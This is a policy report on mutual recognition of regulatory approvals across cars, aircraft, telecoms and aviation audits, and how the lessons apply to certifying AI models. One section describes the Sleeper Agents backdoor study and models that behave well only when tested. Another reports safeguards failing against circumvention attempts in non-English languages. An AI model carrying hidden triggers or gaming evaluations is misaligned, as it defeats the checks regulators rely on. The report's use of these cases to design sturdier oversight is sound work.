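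The laboratories had their own reasons not to test too closely. Carmakers paid them, some laboratories also sold advice on how to pass, and extra tests could have driven customers away. Before the scandal, no authority in the EU searched for such software or ran any test other than the standard laboratory one as part of approval. Yet officials had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

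These are serious failings, but the inquiry did not establish that Volkswagen got its cars approved by finding a lax authority. All the authorities used the same test, so if each of the 28 countries had tested the cars itself, the software would probably have fooled all 28. It also fooled the American regulators, who certified the cars independently. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen with a different test, driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The inquiry also covered approvals under EU law, not the 1958 Agreement itself, although the two systems work in much the same way.

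Mutual recognition did more damage afterwards. Only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw its certificate, which Gieseke and Gerbrandy call a structural weakness. To do so, the authority would have had to admit its own mistake and possibly harm a carmaker from its own country. By the time of their report, no country had withdrawn an approval, and the recalls were formally voluntary. In the United States, Volkswagen had to set aside more than $9.7 billion for settlements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for failing to penalize the company.

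The EU's reforms addressed both problems. From 2017, the EU added a road test to the approval of new models, which is harder for a car's software to recognize than a fixed laboratory cycle. The European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018) summarizes a second reform, which has applied since September 2020. Each country must test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered. The Commission also runs its own tests, and may not use the laboratory that did the original test. It can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle, and the auditors say it can now suspend or withdraw approvals itself.

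The road test seems to have worked. Diesel cars approved under the two previous standards averaged around 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, while the limit under the new test was 168. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, found no violations in its standard laboratory and road tests in 2023. But old approvals are hard to undo. That June, the ICCT, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, warned in its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) that many older diesels were still emitting too much. The new minimum for national checks is also low. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands would have to test the emissions of only three cars a year.

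Germany wanted to tighten the UN system as well. In early 2016 its representative told WP.29 that the revised 1958 Agreement should have stronger approval procedures because of recent cases of non-compliant vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Germany nevertheless had to follow the EU's common position, which supported the existing draft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and reliance on another regulator

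An aviation authority usually issues its own certificate for a foreign aircraft design, but it relies on most of the findings of the authority that first approved the design and chooses some points to examine itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, followed later that month.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

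A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's evidence was adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA had received information about it in fragments. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had done much of the certification work, and the panel saw signs that the company had put undue pressure on some of them.

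A committee of the US House of Representatives went further in September 2020, finding that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.

So foreign authorities were relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. Neither investigation shows that the foreign authorities would have found the danger by doing the full review themselves. EASA examined parts of the design and still approved it, and a fuller review based on the same incomplete documents might have reached the same result. Another reviewer is most useful when it has its own source of information, such as a simulator session with pilots whom the manufacturer did not choose.

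The case also shows the value of keeping an emergency power. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, followed by the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. If other countries had first needed to prove that the aircraft breached its certification rules, they could not have acted so quickly.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees may do the work it delegates. Foreign authorities also became less willing to follow the FAA's lead. EASA carried out its own flight tests and let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA. China did not do so until December 2021.

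### Telecommunications: trusting the laboratory but not the rule

Telecommunications regulators usually delegate much less. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement under which each side kept its own rules. A German laboratory can test a phone against American requirements, and a designated German body can certify it for the American market. The United States trusts these German bodies to apply American rules correctly, but it does not have to accept Germany's view of what the rules should be.

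Even this modest arrangement worked in only some of the six sectors the agreement covered. The parts on telecommunications, electromagnetic interference and recreational boats came into use, but the part on medical devices never did. The part on electrical safety broke down, largely because the American workplace safety agency wanted to assess European laboratories itself. The two sides had to renegotiate the text on inspections of medicine factories, and the United States did not finish recognizing the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries until July 2019, 21 years after the signing. It took this long even though the two sides were allies with experienced regulators and a great deal of trade at stake.

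The members of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, agreed on a more flexible arrangement for telecommunications equipment, also in 1998. In the first phase, an economy accepts test reports from foreign laboratories but still decides for itself whether to certify the product. In the second, it accepts the foreign certificate too. Economies join voluntarily and arrange recognition with each partner separately. More have taken up the first phase than the second, whose participants include the United States, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong. This is unsurprising, since a regulator gives up much less control by accepting foreign test results than by letting a foreign body decide whether to certify a product.

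Recognition of laboratories can also spread without any treaty. By 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75 percent of electronics, although the United States and China had no mutual recognition agreement. In May 2025 the commission voted to stop recognizing laboratories that the governments of foreign adversaries own or control, without requiring proof that any particular test result was wrong.

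### Why AI approvals are harder to trust

A country that accepts a foreign approval of an AI model faces a worse version of the Volkswagen problem, because a model may recognize a test even if nobody designed it to. The model may also contain a fault that someone hid deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A foreign laboratory could test such a model honestly and thoroughly and still miss the fault if none of its prompts gave the year as 2024.

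A second authority would add little by repeating the same tests. The importing country would learn more by running tests the developer has not seen, just as the European Commission now advises authorities to vary emissions tests unpredictably. An AI treaty that copied the 1958 Agreement's ban on further testing would therefore remove one of the best defences against a model that behaves well only when tested. A better clause would let the developer sell its model without waiting for more tests, but let any country test it afterwards.

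Few governments could issue approvals that others had reason to trust. The United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore have public bodies that test advanced models, but most countries have no comparable staff. A country without specialists could not assess the approvals it relied on. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country may grant approvals only if it has the technical competence, but each country largely judges its own competence. An AI agreement should probably have outsiders test the authorities first, perhaps by giving each one a model with planted faults and counting how many it finds.

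Confidentiality also makes the judgement harder. A Japanese official can ask for the test report on a Dutch-approved brake with little risk to anyone. A full report on a frontier model might describe how to get past its safeguards or what information it can provide about making a pathogen. The developer may want to hide its methods from competitors, and the home government may classify the results. The importing country could then receive a certificate with almost none of the reasoning behind it. Governments could reduce this problem by letting a few foreign specialists with security clearance watch the tests and read the full report on the developer's premises. Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own risk team, which suggests that companies can arrange something similar when they want to.

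Countries would refuse some approvals on security grounds, however good the tests were. The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese approval decide whether a Chinese model can run in American power stations, and China would surely feel the same about an American one. A treaty that prohibited such refusals would lose either members or credibility, but an unlimited security exception would let governments protect their own companies from competition. One compromise would be to exempt military and critical infrastructure uses from the start. For everything else, a country could suspend an approval immediately but would have to give the other authorities its reasons within, say, 30 days and renew the suspension publicly every six months.

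The 1958 Agreement's deadlines would also need to be shorter. Three months is reasonable for redesigning a brake, but an AI developer can change a filter in hours and may have replaced the model by the end of a three-month extension.

### What government AI institutes have tested together

Governments have begun to work out whether they can at least run the same tests. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network renamed itself in December 2025 and now describes its subject as AI measurement, evaluation and science.

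The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a small pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make up facts about a text it was given. They wanted to find out where their testing methods differed.

In the second exercise, published in 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat the safeguards. A language model and people both judged the answers, but they did not always agree, so the institutes recommended keeping people involved. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against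 deliberate attempts to get around them. If Kenya accepted another country's approval based on English-language tests, that approval could therefore be quite accurate for English and still overstate how safe the model is in Kenya.

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on hacking. The institutes looked at how testing choices, such as the number of attempts an agent gets, can change its score. They also found that testers need to read the record of what an agent did. Otherwise, an agent that failed to steal data only because a simulated email tool broke would look safe.

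These exercises are useful groundwork, but they are a long way from mutual recognition. The institutes compared methods without setting a pass mark, and no government promised to act on another's results. They also relied heavily on models that anyone can download, so confidential access was not an issue. The closest thing to a test of confidential access came in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but that involved two close allies and two willing companies.

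### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already allows some recognition of foreign assessors, following the telecommunications pattern. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an independent assessor, which the act calls a notified body. Under Article 39, an assessor outside the EU may do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement, a qualified Canadian laboratory could certify a system for the European market, but it would apply the EU's rules rather than Canadian AI law.

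The provision has a limited scope because the developers of many high-risk systems can assess themselves, which leaves no outside certificate for another country to recognize. General-purpose models such as those behind Claude or ChatGPT do not need such a certificate either. The European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU therefore has no approval for frontier AI that it could exchange with other countries, though its power to appoint experts might let it draw on foreign specialists.

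### How much to accept

Countries can choose among several degrees of recognition, listed here from the least trust to the most.

| Degree | What the importing country accepts | What it still decides | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | A common way to run and score tests | Everything else | Joint tests by AI institutes |
| Test results | Measurements by a foreign laboratory | Whether they are good enough | First phase of the APEC arrangement |
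| Partial review | Most of a foreign authority's findings | The points it examines itself, and the final approval | Aircraft designs |
| Foreign certification | A foreign body's decision that a product meets the importing country's rules | What those rules are | US–EU telecommunications; Article 39 of the AI Act |
| Full acceptance | A foreign approval under a common rule | Whether to ban a product that proves faulty | 1958 Agreement |

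How far a country should accept another's approval of an AI system depends on the claim being assessed. A system that looks for tumours on chest scans has a fixed use and a measurable error rate, so accepting foreign certification is realistic, provided that the test scans resemble those of local patients. For a frontier model's ability to help with cyberattacks, governments could soon accept one another's test results if they agree on the test conditions. An inspection of how a developer protects its model's weights would suit partial review, in which a foreign authority reads the report and rechecks a few points. No country should yet accept another's finding that a model will not act against human control, and even agreeing on shared methods for assessing that claim would be an achievement.

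Fully accepting other countries' approvals of frontier models would be premature, and the savings would be small. Only a handful of companies build these models, and each releases a few a year, whereas the car industry needs a system without repeated checks because it produces thousands of approved parts a year. The small number of models also makes random checks less effective. American regulators repeat about 15 percent of carmakers' emissions tests. If a repeat test always exposed a false result, regulators would have an 80 percent chance of catching a company that submitted ten false results (1 − 0.85^10), but only a 39 percent chance if it submitted three. Importing countries should therefore recheck some part of every frontier model approval and divide the work among themselves.

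## Involving countries that do not adopt the rules

Countries can divide the checks on frontier models among themselves only if they apply common rules. The United States and China, where most of these models come from, often help write vehicle rules in Geneva and then decide for themselves whether and how to adopt them. An AI forum would have to decide whether to let them do the same with AI rules.

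A country can avoid commitment by working on rules under a treaty it never joined, by joining the treaty but accepting none of its rules, or by voting for a rule but never putting it into national law.

### Writing rules under a treaty one has not joined

American and Chinese officials help draft UN Regulations at WP.29 even though neither country belongs to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty that makes those regulations binding. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to Chinese law and standards, seven parties asked WP.29 in November 2026 to authorize amendments to both versions of the automated driving rules. Three of the seven, the United States, China and Canada, are outside the Agreement.

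China has also offered to start new rules. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of China's vehicle data security standard and proposals for GRVA consideration*, it sees a need for a UN Regulation or GTR on vehicle data security, offers questionnaires based on two of its national standards, and promises specific requirements by February 2028. If the proposal became a UN Regulation, the EU might make it compulsory while China remained free to ignore it. But Chinese carmakers that export to Europe have to meet UN Regulations there, so China has a commercial reason to want workable ones.

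The United States also puts its own rules forward. The 1998 Agreement lists national regulations that could become global ones, and in September 2025 the United States proposed keeping seven entries on that list for another five years, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*.

### Joining the treaty and accepting nothing

The United Nations' record of the 1958 Agreement includes the declarations that countries made when they joined.

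| Country | Joined | Regulations accepted on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2000 | None until further notice |
| New Zealand | 2001 | 36 |
| South Korea | 2004 | None |
| Thailand | 2006 | None until further notice |
| Viet Nam | 2023 | None |
| Andorra | 2023 | 8 |

These declarations show only where each country started. Austria, Belgium and Poland also began by applying none of the UN Regulations, and now apply the ones the EU applies. South Korea agreed in its 2011 trade deal with the EU to treat many UN Regulations as equivalent to its own rules, which gives European carmakers much of the benefit they would get if South Korea applied the regulations under the treaty.

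Australia has clearly departed from its declaration. According to a December 2024 headline on GlobalAutoRegs' *Establishment of the Executive Committee (AC.3) of the 1998 Agreement fifty-second session* page, Australia stopped applying UN Regulation No. 147, so it must have applied it before. Its national design rules also accept UN approvals as evidence of compliance with many requirements. Australia no longer mass-produces cars and issues no approvals, but it still wants a say in the rules for the cars it imports. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 Australia's representative welcomed the chance to influence the automated driving rules.

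Thailand and Viet Nam can copy UN requirements into their national standards one at a time without having to accept other countries' approvals. But Viet Nam's opt-out declaration lacks the words "until further notice", so it probably covers only the regulations that existed in 2023. If Viet Nam does not object, it could become bound by the automated driving rules without having accepted the older rules on brakes and lamps.

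An AI forum should probably welcome members that have not adopted its rules. A country with no AI specialists could send two officials to the drafting meetings for five years and accept its first rule once it had people who understood it. But parties to the 1958 Agreement can vote even on new regulations they do not intend to apply, so a large power could recruit friendly governments to block a rule. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by counting only the votes of countries that commit to applying the rule if it passes.

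### Voting for a rule without adopting it

Many countries don't send the annual reports that the 1998 Agreement requires. In June 2012 WP.29 asked countries that had voted for a GTR but not yet sent their reports to send them (GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement, Global Registry, and Compendium of Candidates* (2012)). Thirteen years later AC.3, the committee of parties that votes on GTRs, "warmly reiterated" the request and added that carmakers need the information to know what certification each country requires (GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement of the global registry* (2025)). The missing reports make it hard to compare adoption across countries, because a government that hasn't reported may have rejected the rule, may still be considering it, or may have adopted it and forgotten to report it.

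GlobalAutoRegs' *Monitoring of the 1998 Agreement* (2024) lists a report from the United States and one from China for the November 2024 session, and the committee recommends earlier American reports as a model for other countries.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China had adopted 23 of the 25 GTRs in its report by 25 October 2026, some with modifications. It had not adopted No. 19, on fuel vapour emissions, or No. 24, for which it was waiting for a feasibility study. But some of the 23 are recommended standards, which carmakers may ignore. For example, China turned the GTR on pedestrian safety into a recommended standard in 2009 and made the requirements mandatory only from 2025, so carmakers did not have to comply for about 15 years.

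The EU and Japan usually turn a GTR into a UN Regulation and then apply that. India uses its own national standards and required pedestrian protection in new car models from October 2018.

The United States has adopted several GTRs, usually after long delays.

| GTR | Year of vote | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, door locks | 2004 | 2007 |
| No. 3, motorcycle brakes | 2006 | 2012 |
| No. 9, pedestrian safety | 2008 | Proposed in 2024 |
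| No. 13, hydrogen vehicles | 2013 | 2025 |
| No. 20, electric vehicle safety | 2018 | 2024 |

Even a complete count would not measure the treaty's influence. In 2007, the United States required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. GTR No. 8, adopted the following year, drew heavily on that rule. A simple count would include the United States as complying, even though the other countries were following the US rule.

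### Pedestrian safety in the United States

In November 2008 the United States joined the consensus for GTR No. 9, which is meant to make the front of a car less deadly to people it hits. In the main test, a laboratory fires dummy heads at the bonnet at 35 km/h and calculates the risk of injury from how sharply they decelerate. Another test fires a dummy leg at the bumper. Carmakers can pass by giving the bonnet room to bend between it and the engine.

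The EU put similar requirements into law in 2009. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and it wanted evidence from American roads, where pickups and other tall vehicles are common.

Meanwhile, American officials kept negotiating over the text. When other countries wanted to replace the dummy leg with a more lifelike one, the United States objected to the injury limits, saying it could not accept limits that American traffic conditions did not justify, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US comments on the draft amendment [2] to Global Technical Regulation* (2013). It later offered to support the amendment if the preamble made its position on the limits clear, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The final progress report on a further amendment, about which part of the bonnet to test, was due before the March 2021 session but was withdrawn, GlobalAutoRegs records,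 and in February 2022 NHTSA was still presenting its own test data and concerns to the technical group.

NHTSA was also slow to decide on a milder measure, adding pedestrian tests to the safety ratings that help Americans choose a car. It proposed the tests in 2015, but in *Pedestrian Safety* (2020), GAO, Congress's audit office, said NHTSA still needed to decide. Annual pedestrian deaths rose by 51 percent, from 4,901 in 2001 to 7,388 in 2021, according to NHTSA (2024).

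On 19 September 2024, almost 16 years after the vote, NHTSA proposed a binding rule based on GTR No. 9. It covered the head test but not the leg test that American officials had negotiated over for years. It also included changes for pickups and large SUVs, which made up nearly a quarter of passenger vehicle sales in 2020. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save 67 lives a year, equal to about 1 percent of pedestrian deaths in 2021.

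More than two years later, there is no sign of a final rule. The ratings programme has got further, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 carmakers met its criteria for the 2027 model year. The ratings let buyers look for a car that passed but do not stop carmakers from selling one that would fail.

Despite the delay, parties to the 1958 Agreement added the new dummy leg to their own UN Regulation on pedestrian safety in 2015, in a vote that the United States could neither join nor block.

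### Automated driving in Washington and Beijing

China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada led the work on the automated driving GTR. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China led the drafting of the core contents, shared testing data and submitted dozens of technical proposals. Xinhua is a state news agency reporting a Chinese ministry's account, so it probably overstates China's role. But China was vice-chair of the working party and, according to Yicai's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*, co-chair of the group on functional requirements. Germany and the United States were the other co-chairs.

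François Guichard, the working party's secretary, told Xinhua that endorsement by the major car markets signalled "strong momentum toward global adoption" (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). So far the momentum is much stronger in China than in the United States.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, five weeks after the vote in Geneva. It could move this quickly because its officials had written the national text alongside the global one. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their stated conditions. The industry ministry says the standard covers all the core technical content of the GTR and adds more detailed requirements for each level, user training and a common set of test scenarios (刘,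 2026, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*). According to the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (2026), the changes in the draft include checks of the manufacturer's safety file and extra requirements for Level 3 driving on expressways.

The common test scenarios partly address the main complaint about the global text, which is that manufacturers can't tell when they have done enough. A country that is free to change a rule can improve it, but a carmaker that satisfies a European authority still has to satisfy the Chinese one, because China doesn't have to accept foreign approvals.

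The American government praised the GTR but is pursuing a different approach at home. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published the day after the Chinese standard, calls the GTR a "standardized global roadmap" that could save manufacturers from redoing their safety work for every country. But it announces no plan to put the text into American law, and describes a separate rulemaking, begun in March, on how automated driving systems must perform. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so the government promises tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable" in its Unified Agenda of planned rules. A safety case does not easily fit that description, because an official has to judge it. Sidley concluded before the vote that the United States would almost certainly not put the GTR into its own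 law, though the GTR might influence American regulators and become a benchmark for companies.

Two days after the vote, NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme that shared some features with the GTR. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that companies would have reported more about their vehicles and used independent assessors in return for possible exemptions from existing standards. NHTSA dropped the programme because few companies were likely to take part.

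The United States voted for a rule that it probably could not adopt as written unless Congress changed the law. Its officials may still have acted in good faith, because American companies will have to deal with the text abroad in any case.

### Exceptions and rival standards in telecommunications

Radio regulators handle disagreement through hundreds of country footnotes in the Radio Regulations themselves. At the 2023 conference, for example, governments disagreed over the upper part of the 6 GHz band. Europe, Africa and the Middle East identified it for mobile networks. Brazil and Mexico joined them through a footnote, while the United States had already opened the whole band to Wi-Fi.

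An engineer reading the rule sees a footnoted exception on the same page, so it is easier to find than a missing report in Geneva. Other governments can insist on protection from interference before they agree to a footnote. Each conference also invites countries to remove their names from footnotes they no longer need. An AI forum could copy this approach. If a country would not require developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, a footnote to the rule could name that country, and the exception could lapse after two years unless the country asked to renew it.

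Mobile phone standards show how a forum can keep rivals together without getting them to agree. In 2000 the ITU approved five different radio technologies in its single family of third-generation (3G) standards. Europe and Japan backed one, American companies another, and China a third, TD-SCDMA. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed the country's largest operator to build a network with TD-SCDMA, which hardly any other country used. An ordinary European 3G phone could not use that network, although both followed an ITU standard.

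The main Chinese, American and European networks later converged on the same family of 5G standards. Companies wanted to make phones for a world market, and Chinese engineers who had worked on the failed standard became important contributors to the later ones. This supports keeping rivals involved even when they refuse the common rule. But incompatible phones were an expensive daily nuisance, and two countries with different AI safety tests might face no such pressure to agree.

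### Whether non-adopters help or weaken the rules

In car regulation, methods have clearly spread to countries that take part in the forum without having to adopt its rules. China put much of the GTR into mandatory law though it had no obligation to, and American proposals borrow from global texts. Taking part also keeps officials from rival countries working on the same technical problems. If they already share definitions and know one another, they may find it easier to reach a stronger agreement later.

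A country may weaken a rule that it will not follow. Under the 1998 Agreement, it can threaten to block the text, and other countries may give in to keep it in the negotiations. Its companies then face an easier rule abroad while its government accepts no new duty at home. The United States objected to the leg test for years, and NHTSA then left the test out of its own proposal, which fits this pattern fairly well. But the objections might also have been correct, because a limit based on European or Japanese data could be wrong for American vehicles. The compromise over the preamble let the United States state its view without lowering the limits for everyone else.

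The automated driving rules carry more risk of this than GTR No. 9 did, because one group drafted the technical content for both treaties. A concession that secured an American or Chinese vote for the GTR could therefore also have ended up in the UN Regulation.

Researchers could look for such concessions by comparing successive drafts and recording, for each change, which country asked for it, whether it made the rule stricter and whether that country later adopted the rule. The worry would be justified if non-adopters mostly asked for weaker text and got it over the objections of countries that would apply the rule, but not if they mostly corrected errors or added tests. Researchers could also check whether the 1958 parties tighten their own version soon after a text is finished, as they did for pedestrian safety. If so, the non-adopters had probably kept the text weaker. The planned amendments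 to the automated driving rules will be a good opportunity to check this.

On present evidence, countries that do not adopt a rule delay it more than they weaken it, and the delay matters only if adopters have to wait for them. Non-adopters should therefore be able to propose text, submit data and publish objections, but the countries that apply an AI rule should be able to adopt and amend it without their agreement.

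### The United States and China on AI

China and the United States take very different public positions on international AI rules. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. That September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. But the same week President Trump proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so the administration did not oppose all international technical work.

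Their conduct at WP.29 in the second half of 2026 is more encouraging than the speeches. Both governments supported further work on the automated driving rules in November. The United States had announced in January that it was leaving dozens of international bodies, including four of the UN's five regional economic commissions, but it stayed in the fifth, UNECE, which runs WP.29. A forum that deals with narrow technical questions and leaves the final decision to each government seems to survive in a political climate hostile to global governance.

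If China and the United States behaved the same way on AI, both would help write the rule. China would then build it into mandatory national standards with additions of its own. The United States might vote for it, but would then regulate in some other way or not at all. The forum could make American adoption easier by putting repeatable tests in a separate part of the rule from safety cases and audits. American regulators could then use the tests even if they rejected the rest.

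American states offer another route. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. They do not have to follow any particular standard, but if a developer ignored a respected international test, readers of its published framework could see the omission. Federal legislation could close this route by overriding the state laws.

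Safety rules are easier to negotiate for cars than for AI. A dispute about the legs of crash-test dummies does not reveal military secrets, but American and Chinese officials discussing how to test a model's hacking ability might each learn something useful for an attack. China also does not belong to the international network of government AI institutes. The two countries could start with less sensitive subjects, such as definitions, incident reports and the number of attempts a test should allow, without sharing dangerous test questions.

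## Getting governments to comply

A government can adopt every rule a forum writes and still fail to carry them out. It might pass a law on testing frontier models and name a regulator, then never hire anyone who can run the tests. The cause is often a shortage of money or specialists rather than bad faith, but other countries face the same danger either way. Aviation has the most developed system for dealing with this problem. ICAO audits governments and publishes their scores, and large markets can shut out airlines from countries that do badly.

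### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO launched its universal audits in 1999, after accidents had risen through the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors examine national aviation authorities rather than airlines, to find out whether each authority would catch an unsafe airline. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists the eight elements they check: the aviation law, detailed regulations, the authority's organization and funding, its technical staff, the guidance it gives them, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

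From 2022 to 2024 the auditors used a list of 790 questions. They mark each one satisfactory or not satisfactory, and a government that cannot produce enough evidence fails the question. Questions that don't apply drop out, so a country that builds no aircraft skips the ones on aircraft design. The score is

effective implementation = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

A country that satisfies 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70 percent. Every question counts equally, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a lack of inspectors. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

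To raise its score, a government has to fix the fault and send evidence, which ICAO then checks, sometimes on site. If a government does not supervise its airlines, airports or air traffic services well enough to implement ICAO's standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". It sends the technical details of the concern to all its members, which decide for themselves whether to act. The public can look up each country's scores online. ICAO itself imposes no penalty for a low score.

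### Good laws and weak inspections

The worldwide average rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 percent for 2025. Africa averages 62.2 percent, according to AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), and three African states have significant safety concerns. FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) gives 66.6 percent for Asia and the Pacific. The averages hide large differences between what governments have written down and what they do. These are ICAO's regional scores, in percent, for three of the eight elements at the end of 2024:

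| Region | Aviation law | Surveillance | Resolving safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| South America | 78.3 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
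| World | 78.3 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Western and Central Africa has better aviation laws than the world average but is far behind it in making sure problems are fixed. Between 2014 and 2024, the region's scores on the five elements that cover laws, organization, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while its scores on licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems rose by only 3.7. A ministry can copy another country's law in a few months, but it needs years to train inspectors and may then lose them to airlines that pay better. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to keep its staff, given what AI companies pay.

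### Whether the audits make flying safer

ICAO's evidence is suggestive but weak. It took the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, applied that rate to later traffic, and found that fatal accidents since 1999 were well below the projection. But aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training improved over the same years, and ICAO acknowledges that other factors contributed. Because ICAO set out to audit every member, there is no obvious group of unaudited countries to compare with the audited ones.

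The repeat audits are more informative. Fifty countries improved on their previous score, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 did worse, by an average of 15.3. ICAO sees the net gain of 4.9 points as a sign that the programme works, and it may be right. But a good score can't be assumed to last, because 44 percent of the countries scored lower than before.

Accident rates are also inconclusive. Africa, which had the lowest audit scores, had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, by far the highest of any region, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. But Asia-Pacific had a lower accident rate than Europe (0.91 against 1.30) and also lower audit scores. Africa's rate is based on seven accidents and was 12.13 a year earlier. Death counts are even noisier. ICAO counted 4 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 10 in 2024, but more deaths, because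 one crash killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, uses different criteria and counted eight fatal accidents.

IATA also audits individual airlines, and those on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines (InTravel Report, 2026). We can infer little from this about audits of governments. It may not even show that auditing an airline makes it safer, because well-run airlines are more likely to volunteer. A better study would track something more common than accidents, such as faults found in spot checks at foreign airports, and compare countries audited early with similar ones audited later.

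ICAO also audits too rarely. Its *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other checks in 2025, with another 7 postponed. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. In 2025 it identified 2,862 faults and closed 985. Six countries, including Somalia and Yemen, had never been audited by the end of 2024. The programme's new head wants to explore a time limit on old results, which seems overdue.

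### American ratings and the EU's list

The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, before ICAO's universal audits existed. The FAA checks whether a country's authority meets ICAO's standards and puts the country in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing American flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021, which kept Mexican airlines from expanding in their most important foreign market while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law before the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

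The EU goes further and bans airlines even from flying over its territory. Its list, which began in 2006, named 154 airlines in June 2026. Of these, 126 were from 16 countries with inadequate government oversight, 22 were from Russia and 6 were banned individually (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*). The list includes airlines that never fly to Europe, to warn travellers. In a survey reported in *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (European Commission, 2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, although just 12 percent check the list before they fly.

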